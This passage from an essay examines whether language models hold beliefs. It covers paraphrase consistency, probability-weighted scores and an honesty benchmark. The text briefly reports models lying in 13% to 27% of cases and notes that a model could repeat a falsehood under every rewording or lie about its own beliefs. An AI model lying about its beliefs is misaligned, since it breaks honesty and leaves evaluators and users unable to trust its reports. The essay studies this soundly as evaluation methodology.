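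The check requires all five answers to agree, so a model that leans clearly but not overwhelmingly towards an answer will often count as having no belief. If each answer independently has a 90% chance of being "yes", all five agree only 59% of the time, and at 70% they agree 17% of the time. The "no belief" category therefore combines ignorance, mild uncertainty and real contradiction, which Hofweber and colleagues would want to keep apart.

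The number of recognised beliefs also affects the honesty scores. Llama 3.2 1B lied in 13% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 27%, but a model with fewer recognised beliefs has fewer chances to lie. When Ren and colleagues removed the examples without a belief, larger models still tended to lie more often, though the trend was weaker.

The check is much less strict as a test of synonyms. Repeating a question three times measures noise, and at temperature zero the repeats would nearly always agree. The indirect questions vary the wording, but they ask for something slightly different, and Ren and colleagues don't use them for numerical facts. A model that gave one poverty rate when asked for "the rate" and another when asked for "the share of people in poverty" could still pass. The benchmark also leaves out opinions and disputed matters, where answers seem most likely to shift, so it doesn't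 support a claim that a model believes an essay deserves a 7.

### Weighing the replies

The thin-margin reply works well when a model writes its score directly. In the invented example where a synonym turned a 7 into an 8, the probability-weighted score barely moved, so if the model has anything like an opinion of the essay, there is little sign that it changed. But the reply needs evidence that the margin between the two scores was thin, and most of the experiments on rewording didn't record logits. The reply would fail if the weighted score moved from 3 to 8. Even where it succeeds, it supports only a belief that the score is "somewhere around 7", so the sceptic is right that neither 7 nor 8 reports that belief exactly.

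A belief can be weak even when its probability is far from the middle. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how well a belief persists across a model's wider set of beliefs. Models were most stable on the locations of cities, with a median of 0.88, and less stable on what medicines treat, at 0.71. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones moved more under repeated challenge in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject. Challenging a model differs from rewording a question, but the result shows that a single probability doesn't measure how firmly a model holds a view.

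Treating a belief as a disposition expressed across many wordings fits how we describe people. Someone who believes that a bridge is safe will usually say so and walk across it, and one odd answer to an oddly phrased question doesn't show that they lack the belief. Some evidence from models looks similar. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested paraphrases of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-4.1's share of correct answers from 76.3% to 73.7% and raised its share of abstentions from 9.6% to 11.4%. For the tiny Qwen3 0.6B, wrong answers fell by 8.7 percentage points and abstentions rose by 7.9. A changed answer can therefore reflect a change in how readily a model gives an answer, rather than a switch from one view to another.

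*Assertion and Belief* (2026) reports a judgement that persisted when sentences were reworded. People find it absurd to say "the side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", although both halves could be true. Nearly all the models tested judged such sentences much as people do. The experimenters paraphrased the second half or inserted extra material in the middle, and no family of models accepted the new versions more often than the originals. This comparison uses overall acceptance rates, so individual judgements may still have changed.

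The dispositional reply can be used to excuse any variation in answers. If ten wordings give scores between 6 and 8, it makes sense to say that the model rates the essay at about 7. But if five give 2 and five give 9, the average is 5.5, a score the model never gave, and there is no good reason to call it the model's belief. Smolin and Wilder's method guards against this by requiring the supposed belief to predict answers that were not used to estimate it. One could test synonyms in a similar way, by estimating a model's view from some wordings and checking whether that estimate predicts its answers under the rest.

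The remaining reply is that the wordings aren't truly synonymous. "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" may suggest that the questioner doubts it, and a person might answer it more cautiously than the plain question. A model trained to predict text could pick up the same hint from the way people use the phrase. Such hints explain some shifts, especially between words such as "correct" and "appropriate". They are a less convincing explanation for the JudgeSense coherence templates, which use the same key word and scale. A shared hint should also push different models in roughly the same direction, yet on the Political Compass, "perceive" had opposite effects on Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5. Unless people who make this reply predict the direction of a shift in advance, they can use it to explain away every inconsistency.

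None of these replies shows that a consistent answer is sincere, since a model could repeat the same falsehood under every paraphrase. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* warns that models can hallucinate or lie when asked about their beliefs.

### What each view lets us say

Suppose a model answers that a patient's risk of kidney disease is 30%. The table shows what each view allows us to conclude from that answer, from the answers to many paraphrases of the question, and from the model's decisions in other tasks.

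| View | One prompt | Many wordings | Behaviour in other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sceptical argument | The model wrote "30%" | If the numbers differ, they don't report a belief | The decisions may follow a pattern, but this doesn't make the number a report |
| Keeling and Street | The model may have a credence, but this number is unreliable evidence of it | An average needs a reason to think that it tracks a credence | A credence is one possible explanation |
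| Herrmann and Levinstein | Very little without looking inside the model | Evidence about coherence, which comes in degrees | Evidence of use, if changing an internal state changes the decisions |
| The behavioural test that Ward and colleagues use | A first sign of a belief | A belief, if the answers are consistent enough | Further support, if the decisions fit the answers |
| Smolin and Wilder | A fairly good measurement, if the model is capable | Possibly a better measurement, though they didn't test it | The model acts as if it had a degree of belief |

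On any of these views, we can describe the model's behaviour without using the word "belief". After one prompt at temperature zero, we can say that the model answered 30% to that question in that wording. After twenty paraphrases, we might say that its answers centre on 30% and mostly fall between 25% and 35%. If it also recommends screening when the cut-off is 20% and advises against it when the cut-off is 33.3%, we can say that it acts as if the risk were between 20% and 33.3%.

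A model's answers can also be consistent across paraphrases without guiding its decisions. For example, a model might state a probability of 30% under all twenty paraphrases and still advise against screening when the cut-off is 10%.
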